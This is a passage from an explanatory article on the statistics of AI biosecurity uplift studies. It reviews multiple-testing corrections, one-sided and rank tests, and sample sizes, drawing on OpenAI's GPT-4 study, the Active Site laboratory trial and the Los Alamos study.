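1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

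or 92%. On average there would be two or three false alarms, and a researcher who reported only those could make a useless model look dangerous.

The tests in this study were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks and accurate answers are also likely to be complete. If the model arm happens to contain stronger biologists, many of its scores will rise together. False alarms therefore cluster, so many studies have none and others have several. The average number of false alarms stays at 2.5, but the chance of at least one falls below 92%, by an amount that depends on how closely the scores are related.

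The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 50 tests to at most 5%, however the tests are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated.

The table shows how much harder the correction makes it to detect an effect in a study with 25 people in each arm, one-sided tests and 80% power. The false-alarm figures are calculated assuming the tests are independent.

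| Number of tests | Chance of any false alarm, uncorrected | Bonferroni cut-off | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 1.17 |

Correcting for 50 tests raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to nearly 1.2. (A rougher calculation, using the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution, gives 1.1.) The correction also reduces the chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation from 54% to 8%.

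OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for, so its cut-off could have been less strict than 0.001. But even with a correction for ten tests, the study could have detected only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes".

### The footnote on total accuracy

After the correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, cited this in a critique in early 2024, arguing that OpenAI had used the wrong test and that its data were more worrying than its conclusion.

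His main premise is that the Bonferroni correction is for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one is statistically significant. He argues that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate.

This is right about the overall question but not about all 50 tests. Having a hypothesis does not reduce the number of false alarms if researchers test it in 50 ways and would treat any success as confirmation. They need some correction for multiple testing to claim that GPT-4 helped with one stage or on one measure. They can test whether it made people more accurate overall by averaging each person's five accuracy scores and running a single test.

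Averaging also reduces the noise from individual tasks, which would help even without the correction. Suppose that GPT-4 raises accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task, and that a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Because averages vary less than single scores, the gain in the average is about 0.75 of its own standard deviation. A single test on the average would detect this gain about 84% of the time, compared with 8% for a test on any one task after correcting for 50 tests. It is therefore quite possible for total accuracy to show a significant gain when no single task does.

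The footnote gives no p-value and does not specify whether it refers to the experts, the students or both, yet Marcus also takes the significance of total accuracy as established. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant in a one-sided test only if the standard deviation of their average scores were below about 1.9 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale. The students' gain of 0.25 points would require a standard deviation below about 0.5, which is implausible. The footnote therefore probably refers to the experts, or to both cohorts combined. It concerns only total accuracy, so Walsh's statement that the results would have been significant without the correction is too broad.

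The usual reply to Marcus is that choosing the outcome after seeing the data brings back the problem the correction was meant to solve. With five measures, a researcher could have tested the total for each and then claimed that the most impressive result answered the obvious question. If the five totals were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 23%, or 40% if the researcher could also choose between the cohorts.

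How much this matters here is debatable. Accuracy is the first measure OpenAI lists and the subject of its main conclusion, so it was the natural choice and nobody had to search through the data to find it. But OpenAI does not report having chosen it in advance as the main outcome, so it is fair to discount the result somewhat. Knowing the missing p-value would help a lot. A value of 0.04 would be weak evidence under these circumstances, whereas anything below 0.005 would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for ten totals.

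Marcus also makes an argument that does not depend on the p-value. On all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, which he compares to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison treats the five results as independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If experts' scores on each pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five averages would favour the GPT-4 group by luck would be about 1 in 6. The figure for counts of high scores would differ, but the consistency is much weaker evidence than he suggests. The same objection applies to an academic he quotes, who expected a combined analysis to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons across the two cohorts pointed the same way.

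He has a stronger case that a null result from groups of 25 cannot show that GPT-4 is safe. OpenAI agrees that significance tests are a poor guide here, and suggests that missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Yet its main finding is that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", and supporting that claim requires an upper limit on the uplift. If the footnote refers to the experts, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy gain could reach 1.9 points. It is hard to judge whether that is still mild, and OpenAI says it does not know what size of increase would be meaningful.

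Marcus's case for uplift among experts is reasonable but unconfirmed. The data suggest that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped experts give more accurate answers. The larger study he recommends, with one planned test, could have settled the question. His suggestion that non-experts are less of a worry is weaker, because the students had a model that sometimes refused to help.

### Less costly ways to handle many tests

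The simplest remedy is for researchers to name one *primary outcome* before collecting data, test it at the full 5% level, and treat everything else as secondary. OpenAI, for example, could have named experts' average accuracy or the average over both cohorts. To show that they chose the outcome in advance, researchers can *preregister* the study by depositing the plan somewhere they cannot later change it. A public plan for a biosecurity study might reveal sensitive methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent reviewers check them.

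If researchers want to draw conclusions about individual tasks, Holm's method is better than the Bonferroni correction, because it gives the same protection against false alarms and never finds fewer significant results. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, they divide 0.05 by one fewer for the next p-value, and continue until one fails. The first cut-off is the same as Bonferroni's, so if no p-value passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm. Holm's method therefore could not have made any of OpenAI's comparisons significant.

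Controlling the *false discovery rate* is more lenient than controlling the chance of even one false alarm. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the smallest of five p-values has a cut-off of 0.01, the next 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. Researchers find the largest p-value that meets its own cut-off, then call that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.

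Here is how the methods would treat five invented p-values, one for each task:

| P-value | No correction | False discovery rate | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | significant | significant | significant | significant |
| 0.011 | significant | significant | significant | not significant |
| 0.020 | significant | significant | not significant | not significant |
| 0.045 | significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
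| 0.200 | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |

The same data give between one and four significant tasks depending on the method, which is a good reason to choose the method in advance. Controlling the false discovery rate seems the better choice for secondary outcomes in a study meant to give early warning of danger, because a false alarm about one task usually leads only to more testing.

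Researchers can also analyse all the tasks together in one *mixed model*, which treats each score as a sum:

score = average for the task + the person's general ability + effect of model access + noise

A mixed model with terms for the task and the person gives a single estimate of the effect of language model access, while allowing for some tasks being harder and some people being better at all of them. Without the term for the person, the analysis would treat 25 people doing five tasks as 125 independent observations, the same mistake as counting every expert's rating of a RAND plan separately. When everyone completes every task, the mixed model gives practically the same result as a t-test on each person's average. It is more useful when people complete different numbers of tasks, or when researchers want to test whether a language model helps more with some stages than others. Zhang and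 colleagues used mixed models with terms for the participant and the question to compare the style and content of answers in their two arms, and controlled the false discovery rate across benchmarks.

Whatever correction method researchers use, they should publish enough for readers to try a different one. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and ask for both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. A raw p-value for total accuracy would have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's GPT-4 study. The same issue arose in the later Amazon study, where Gupta and colleagues also used a Bonferroni correction.

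### One-sided and two-sided tests

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which test only for differences in the model's favour. A two-sided test splits its 5% false-positive rate between the two directions, so a gain has to be larger to count as significant. With 25 people in each arm, the observed gain must be about 1.7 standard errors in a one-sided test and 2.0 in a two-sided one. The minimum detectable effect rises from 0.71 standard deviations in a one-sided test to 0.81 in a two-sided one, and a two-sided study would need over a quarter more participants to detect the same effect.

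A one-sided test suits a study meant only to detect uplift, because a model that makes people worse at planning attacks needs no more restrictions than one that has no effect. However, researchers cannot then use the test to claim that a model made people worse. In RAND's study, for example, teams with a model scored lower on biological feasibility than the internet-only teams, although the difference could easily have been due to chance.

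Researchers must also choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. If they test for a gain because the model arm did better, but would have tested for a loss had it done worse, a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test might even settle the dispute over total accuracy. If the footnote refers to a one-sided test on the experts, and their average scores had a standard deviation between about 1.55 and 1.85 points, the gain of 0.88 would be significant in that test but not in a two-sided one.

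### Comparing averages or ranks

OpenAI repeated its comparisons with the *Mann-Whitney test* and again found nothing significant after correction. In this test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, researchers rank everyone from both arms together by score and check whether people in one arm tend to rank higher, instead of comparing average scores.

The invented study has ten people in each arm, which makes 100 possible pairs of a model user and a control participant. The model user scores higher in 64 of them, counting ties as half. If the model had no effect, we would expect 50. The Mann-Whitney p-value is about 0.3, close to the t-test's 0.28.

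The tests differ more when a few scores are extreme. If the best model user had scored 10 instead of 8, the average gain would have risen from 1.0 to 1.2 points and the t-test's p-value would have fallen to 0.24. The Mann-Whitney result would not have changed, because that person was already ranked first. A rank test ignores the size of the lead, which protects against a single freak score but is a weakness if the main worry is that a model makes a few people much more capable. It could easily miss a model that turns two of 25 people into competent attackers and doesn't help the rest.

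The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions "a significant outlier" in its comparison of two groups of ten, where a rank test would be a useful check. The report concludes from the small sample and the outlier that neither of the two models offers material uplift to novices. Neither kind of test supports that conclusion, because a small sample with an outlier makes the result less certain, and there was no group with internet access alone to compare against.

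OpenAI's scoring rules are another reason to check the result with a rank-based test. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Rules like this can push many scores to the bottom of the scale. With 25 people per arm, the t-test is usually reliable for uneven scores at the ordinary 0.05 level, but it is less reliable at 0.001, where the result depends on very rare outcomes. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks, is more robust, and when scores follow a bell curve it needs only about 5% more participants than the t-test for the same power.

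### Counting scores of eight or more

OpenAI also counted how many people in each arm scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, because an average gain of 0.88 points does not show whether anyone became dangerous. In principle only a 10 meant a successful answer, but OpenAI considered scores near 10 worrying too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, though none of the differences was significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were not useful on most tasks because too few people reached them.

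OpenAI used Barnard's test for these counts. The test compares two success rates in small groups. Researchers assume that both arms have the same true rate. For every possible value of that rate, they calculate the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed, and take the highest chance as the p-value. Fisher's exact test, a more common alternative, also treats the total number of successes as fixed, which usually makes it more cautious in small samples.

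Marcus highlights the formulation task, where 1 of 25 experts reached the cut-off with the internet alone and 4 of 25 did with GPT-4. He notes that experts with the model were four times as likely to succeed. One more success in the internet-only arm would have halved that ratio. Barnard's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12 and Fisher's gives 0.17, before any correction for the other tasks.

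He also objects that the cut-off is arbitrary and throws away information. With a cut-off of 8, a rise from 2 to 7 counts as no improvement, while a rise from 7 to 8 counts in full. The loss of power can be large. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 4% of people reach the cut-off without a model. A gain of 0.7 standard deviations would raise this to about 15%. These rates are close to those in the formulation task, 1 in 25 and 4 in 25. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided t-test on the original scores would detect such a gain nearly 80% of the time. Barnard's test on the cut scores would detect it only about a third of the time.

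The formulation result is about what a fairly large effect would produce, though luck alone could also explain it. Splitting the scores at a cutoff made it harder to tell the two explanations apart.

Still, the number of people who reach a dangerous level may matter more than the average score, since a model that raises everyone from 2 to 3 may pose little risk. It makes sense to use the full scores for the main test and also report how many people got each score, so that readers can apply their own cut-off. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports the later study's results as pass rates, which are easy to understand but have the same weakness of not showing whether people who failed came close.

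## Rare successes in laboratory trials

A pass rate is even less informative when hardly anyone passes. Hong and colleagues had this problem in the Active Site trial, the largest randomised study so far of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. Nine of its 153 participants completed the main sequence of tasks.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so refusals probably mattered less than in the RAND study.

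Participants worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals, equipment and a list of supplies, but no instructions beyond safety training. The primary outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together model the core work of making a virus.

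The design was stronger than those of earlier studies in several ways. Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before the trial began and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm. Two couriers, who took no part in the assessment, collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before staff tested them. Success depended on laboratory measurements, so disagreement between experts added little noise. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions stayed in the main analysis, and any task they had not completed counted as a failure.

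| Task | Internet arm (76 people) | Model arm (77 people) | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |
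| Handling liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |

The 95% confidence interval for the primary risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With one more success in the model arm and one fewer in the internet arm, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

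### A plan for forty-five successes

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core sequence, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each arm for 90% power. The calculation is easy to reproduce:

1. If the model had no effect and everyone succeeded at the average of those two rates, 29.6%, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.296 × 0.704 / 75), or 7.5 percentage points.
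2. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed gap of 1.645 standard errors, which is 12.3 points.
3. If the true rates were 18.8% and 40.4%, the standard error would be √((0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 75), or 7.2 points.
4. The true gap of 21.6 points would then be about 1.3 standard errors above the 12.3 needed, and a study in that position finds a significant result 90% of the time.

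The arithmetic was sound, but two of the assumed success rates were much too high. The plan assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. There were five successes in the internet arm and four in the model arm, compared with the roughly 14 and 31 that were planned for.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. If they had been right, the trial would still have had about 76% power.

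Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. That would be true if the tasks were independent, but multiplying the three rates for the internet arm gives 1.2%, while the actual rate was 6.6%. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed with the cells before starting on the virus. People who managed one of the harder tasks were also more likely to manage the other. Anyone planning a trial with a combined outcome therefore needs to estimate how strongly successes cluster, as well as the success rate for each task.

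### Dividing nine successes between two arms

Fisher's exact test treats the total number of successes, nine in this trial, as fixed, so its p-value depends only on how chance would divide them between the arms. If the model had no effect, each success was about equally likely to fall in either arm, so the division resembles nine coin tosses. The reported p-value of 0.759 is the probability that four or more successes would fall in the model arm by chance. It is above one half because the test is one-sided and the model arm did slightly worse.

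The result would have been significant only if at least eight of the nine successes had been in the model arm (p = 0.018 for eight). A split of seven to two gives p = 0.086. If only four people had succeeded, no split could have been significant, since even four to none gives p = 0.062.

The next table shows how many successes the model arm would have needed for a significant result, depending on the number in the internet arm.

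| Successes among 76 with the internet | Fewest successes needed among 77 with a model | Risk ratio at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | infinite |
| 1 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 42 | 54 | 1.3 |

The last two rows match the actual internet-arm results for the core sequence and for growing cells. With the same participants, the trial could detect a much smaller relative improvement in the common outcome, growing cells, than in the rare one, the core sequence.

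The formula for the uncertainty in a risk ratio shows why. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

where 4 and 5 are the successes in each arm and 77 and 76 are the participants. Without the two participant terms, the answer would be 0.67, so the 144 people who did not complete the sequence contribute almost nothing. A 95% interval calculated this way extends from the estimate divided by 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by 3.6. (Hong and colleagues used a better method for small counts, which gives a factor of 3.3.) If ten times as many people had taken part and the same nine had succeeded, the interval for the ratio would have been practically as wide.

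Hong and colleagues originally registered a *z-test*, which compares two success rates by assuming that the difference between them follows a bell curve. That assumption works well when both arms have plenty of successes and failures, but with only a few successes, the possible results are too widely spaced and too lopsided to fit the curve. For a split of seven to two, the z-test would give a p-value of 0.045, about half the exact figure, so a result that chance produces fairly often would count as significant.

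The researchers therefore specified Fisher's test in the analysis plan before unblinding. They did not yet know which arm had done better, so they could not have chosen the test to favour one side, and the change does little to weaken the result. It also made no difference to the conclusion about the core sequence, for which the z-test gives 0.64.

### Less power than the reported figures

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its statistical power using the internet arm's actual success rate. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures appear too high for the test they used.

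At a base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means that 12.3% of the model arm would succeed, and an odds ratio of 3 means that 17.4% would. The exact power of Fisher's test is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs of success counts that would give a significant result.

| True odds ratio | Reported power | Z-test, by normal approximation | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 24% |
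| 3 | 73% | 67% | 59% |

The normal approximation overstates the power of Fisher's test by eight or nine percentage points, and the reported figures are slightly higher than the approximation. The gap arises because p-values change in large jumps when counts are small. With nine successes in total, the p-value falls from 0.086 to 0.018, with no possible value in between. Averaged over the possible totals, Fisher's test would give a false positive only about 2% of the time at this base rate, instead of the intended 5%, which lowers its power. Barnard's test, which OpenAI used for its counts of high scores, would probably have recovered some of that power.

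Even the exact figures depend on an uncertain base rate, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. But on any of these calculations, the trial would probably have failed to detect an effect if the model had doubled the odds of success. For a task that half the internet arm could do, the power to detect the same odds ratio would have been 67% by the normal approximation, twice the figure for the core sequence.

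### Zero successes

When nobody in an arm succeeds, the data still put an upper limit on the true success rate. If each person has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

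| People, all of whom fail | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 77 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If ten novices with a model all fail, as many as one in four similar novices might be able to do the task. Showing that fewer than 1% could do it would take about 300 failures in a row.

This limit applies to a success rate, not to uplift. If none of the 76 participants in an internet arm succeeded, the true success rate could be nearly 4%, or so low that any success in the model arm would be a very large relative gain. The confidence interval for the risk ratio would then have no upper bound.

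### Growing cells

The best evidence that models helped comes from the task of growing cells, where success was common. Among all participants, 53 of 77 succeeded with a model and 42 of 76 without one (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analysed the participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each arm. Of these, 51 succeeded with a model and 40 without one (79.7% against 62.5%), a significant difference (p = 0.025).

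The model arm had 11 more successes than the internet arm in both analyses. Restricting the comparison to regular attenders removed two successes from each arm, along with 11 failures from the model arm and 10 from the internet arm. The gap in success rates widened because the arms became smaller while the difference in successes stayed the same.

This second analysis is relevant because a determined attacker would not stop coming to the laboratory. But attendance comes after randomisation, and access to a model might affect it. If struggling model users gave up while struggling internet users stayed, the comparison would overstate the model's benefit. The analysis excluded almost equal numbers from the two arms, 13 and 12, which is reassuring but does not prove that the same kinds of people left each arm.

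The change of test also mattered for growing cells. That task had 95 successes and 58 failures, enough for the z-test to work reasonably well. The simplest z-test, which does not adjust for whole-number counts, gives a p-value of 0.042 for all participants, so the originally registered test could have made this result significant too.

Neither result is strong evidence on its own. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a distinct skill and thought a correction would be overly conservative. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance cut-off to 0.0125, and both p-values (0.025 and 0.042) are above that. A modest benefit for this task is still the most natural interpretation, partly because the model users who succeeded also tended to succeed sooner.

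### Credit for partial progress

Hong and colleagues also registered an intermediate milestone for each task, to distinguish people who came close from those who barely started. A larger share of model users than of controls reached it for growing cells (75% against 65%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring RNA (18% against 9%). For producing the virus, the share was 13% in both arms. None of the differences was significant. The milestones came late in each task, so they only partly showed how far people got.

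The milestone for the virus task was also not really an intermediate step, since 14 people in the model arm succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone. This happened because the milestone was measured differently from final success, and Hong and colleagues had lowered the threshold for success to a fifth of its original value. They lowered it before unblinding, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied.

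They then divided the four tasks after the liquid-handling exercise into 22 smaller steps. The model arm had a higher completion rate than the other arm on 21 of them, all except the last step in assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) If the steps were independent, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps are even less independent than the five OpenAI tasks that Marcus compared to coin tosses, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already completed the first four.

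A better analysis counts each person once per task. Hong and colleagues recorded the furthest step each participant reached and fitted an *ordinal regression*, which estimates how much model access raises the odds of getting past any given step. Participants who failed a task still add information, even if they only got as far as requesting materials. The estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task, which favours the models but not overwhelmingly. For comparison, a one-sided p-value of 0.04 corresponds very roughly to a probability of 96% when the analysis assumes little in advance.

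This version of the regression uses the same odds ratio for every step in a task. If models help people start a task but not finish it, that ratio averages the early benefit with the lack of one later, so it overstates how much models help people finish. The DNA task may be an example, since the model arm led at every step except the last.

Measuring partial progress also requires accurate records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA task using participants' notebooks and conversations. In the original data, 60 people in the model arm had requested materials and 56 had requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of them right. Of the 60, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded at the practical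 stage, and 12 did.

Under the original coding, about 21% of those who chose correctly went on to succeed, which suggests that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. Under the new coding, the figure is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice about which materials to choose, so part of the failure was due to the models' answers rather than the novices' lack of practical skill. The 41% may overestimate how often the other participants would have succeeded if they had chosen correctly, because those who did so were probably more capable in general.

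The effect on the comparison between arms is less clear. If the original coding was equally generous to both arms, the model arm's lead at that step could be real. But models may have encouraged people to request more options, which would have earned the model arm extra credit for guessing. Hong and colleagues found that model users made their first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at similar rates.

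### Time to success

A final count of successes doesn't show how long they took. For growing cells, half the model arm had succeeded after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet arm. Many people never succeeded, and an average of completion times would ignore them. Hong and colleagues instead averaged the days each person spent without succeeding over a fixed 53-day period, counting all 53 days for anyone who never succeeded.

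The average was 39.3 days for the internet arm and 33.3 for the model arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.0, p = 0.02). This measure combines speed with success, so a shorter average can mean that the same people finished earlier, that more people finished, or both. Participants could also work on several tasks in parallel, and some of the difference may reflect the order in which they did them.

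For the core sequence, the averages were 51.9 and 52.0 days. Almost everyone was counted for the full period, so timing could add very little information. Time to success is generally most useful for outcomes that many people reach, but those are also the outcomes for which an ordinary comparison of success rates is most adequate.

### Pooling all five tasks

Hong and colleagues' most ambitious attempt to get more information from the results was a *Bayesian* model, which combines the data with assumptions stated in advance about which effects are plausible. They analysed all five tasks together, accounting for each participant's general skill and each task's difficulty. The model allowed the effect of language models to differ between tasks but pulled the five estimates towards one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes relied partly on data from the others.

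This gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A *credible interval* contains the true value with the stated probability if the statistical model and its assumptions are right. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that language models help.

The pooled analysis makes better use of the data than six separate tests. It also moved the estimate for the core sequence from 0.79 (slightly harmful) to 1.32 (moderately helpful), although no one else had completed the sequence. The change came largely from the other tasks, including two outside the core sequence. Using those tasks is reasonable if help with growing cells or measuring RNA is a good guide to help with the whole sequence. The estimate could mislead if models are good at the easier parts but bad at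 the part that stops most people.

The data do little to settle whether to pool information across tasks. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the analysis by how well each predicted observations left out of the fitting. Adding a term for each person's skill greatly improved the predictions (a score of −309 against −363, where higher is better), but pooling across tasks hardly changed them (−309.0 against −310.8). The main estimates were similar across versions, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

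Post-hoc analyses like this one deserve less weight than planned ones because researchers choose them after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues had a good reason to build the pooled model, because the planned tests had too little power. But researchers are more likely to run further analyses after disappointing results than after satisfying ones, and there are many defensible ways to pool five tasks. Hong and colleagues limited the problem by publishing their code, comparing several versions and labelling the analysis as post-hoc. The ratio of 1.42 is probably a better guess about the average effect than 0.79, but a new trial should test it.

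Active Site's summary does not make this distinction clear. Right after the 5% and 7% completion rates, it mentions wide confidence intervals and gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. That range comes from the pooled model. The planned comparison of the same two rates gives a considerably wider range, 0.24 to 2.62.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

Before the Active Site trial, laboratory studies had at most about ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave five employees internet access and another five internet access plus ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. None of the ten had laboratory experience. They had two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria, and an expert offered help to anyone who got stuck.

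On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, as did one of the five without it (p = 0.26, one-sided Fisher's test). After two attempts, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished (p = 0.50). A final laboratory check confirmed the intended product for three of those four and two of those three. If the true rates on a first attempt were 60% and 20%, a study of this size would find a significant difference about 14% of the time.

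One of the few earlier laboratory studies that Hong and colleagues mention is a smaller pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people. If eight people are split evenly, the result is significant in a one-sided Fisher's test only if everyone with the model succeeds and everyone without it fails.

The Los Alamos team argues that statistical power is the wrong standard for such studies. They say formal hypothesis tests do not make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. They also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

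Some observations from laboratory trials are persuasive without a significance test, because one clear case is enough to show that something can happen. During preliminary work, for example, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with voice and video became confused when it told them to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. This also suggested a possible safeguard, in which models decline to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

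A detailed description of five people using a model does not measure uplift, and large differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. The team concludes that its results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but they are equally consistent with no uplift. The team also concedes that smaller studies are not automatically sufficient and that a larger one is more likely to capture important behaviour.

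Its suggested rule for sample size has a similar problem. The team proposes a model arm about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for 100 people. The stated aim is to observe successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but it is not obvious why the chance of giving up should equal the frequency of success. Even if it did, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Solving the 3/n rule for n shows that a 95% chance would take about 300 people.

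The team also recommends tasks that very few people in the control arm can complete, because a task that most can do leaves little room for improvement. This works if models help enormously, since five successes in the model arm and none in the control arm would be significant in a trial the size of Active Site's. If models help only modestly, a very hard task produces few successes in either arm. The team's suggestion to divide the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one deals with this better. In the Active Site trial, participants who failed to grow cells could not attempt the virus task, so the trial produced no data on how they would have done at it.

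A trial can combine careful description with an adequate sample. Rodriguez and colleagues explained some of the failures in the Active Site trial by reading transcripts and notebooks, and that trial had 77 people in its model arm.

### Trials with newer models

The Active Site result applies to the models and users of mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions better. These improvements in advice do not show how much novices would achieve with it. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as a future possibility.

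Users may also get better at using the models. Two in five people in the model arm never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of lab work, and participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. These comparisons were not randomised, and struggling participants may have asked more questions.

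Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, argued in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that such trials should run about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant, and took four people more than a year. He considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than finding money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap.

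It would not solve the problem of rare successes, though. If the internet arm again had only five successes, the 95% interval for the risk ratio would run from the estimate divided by about 2.3 to the estimate multiplied by about 2.3, even if the success rate of a new model's users were known exactly.

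## How many participants a study needs

More participants would have helped nearly every study described so far. How many more depends mainly on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. A few dozen people are enough to detect a model raising the success rate from 10% to 50%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes more than 3,500.

### The smallest effect worth detecting

Researchers have not agreed on how much uplift for novices counts as meaningful, as Hong and colleagues note, and OpenAI said much the same about its own scores. Righetti, in his post for METR, mentions 15 percentage points, but only as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own. That range is a cautious guess about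 how large effects tend to be, not an estimate of how large they must be to be dangerous. The guidelines also recommend setting a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, and warn against borrowing conventional effect sizes without a field-specific reason.

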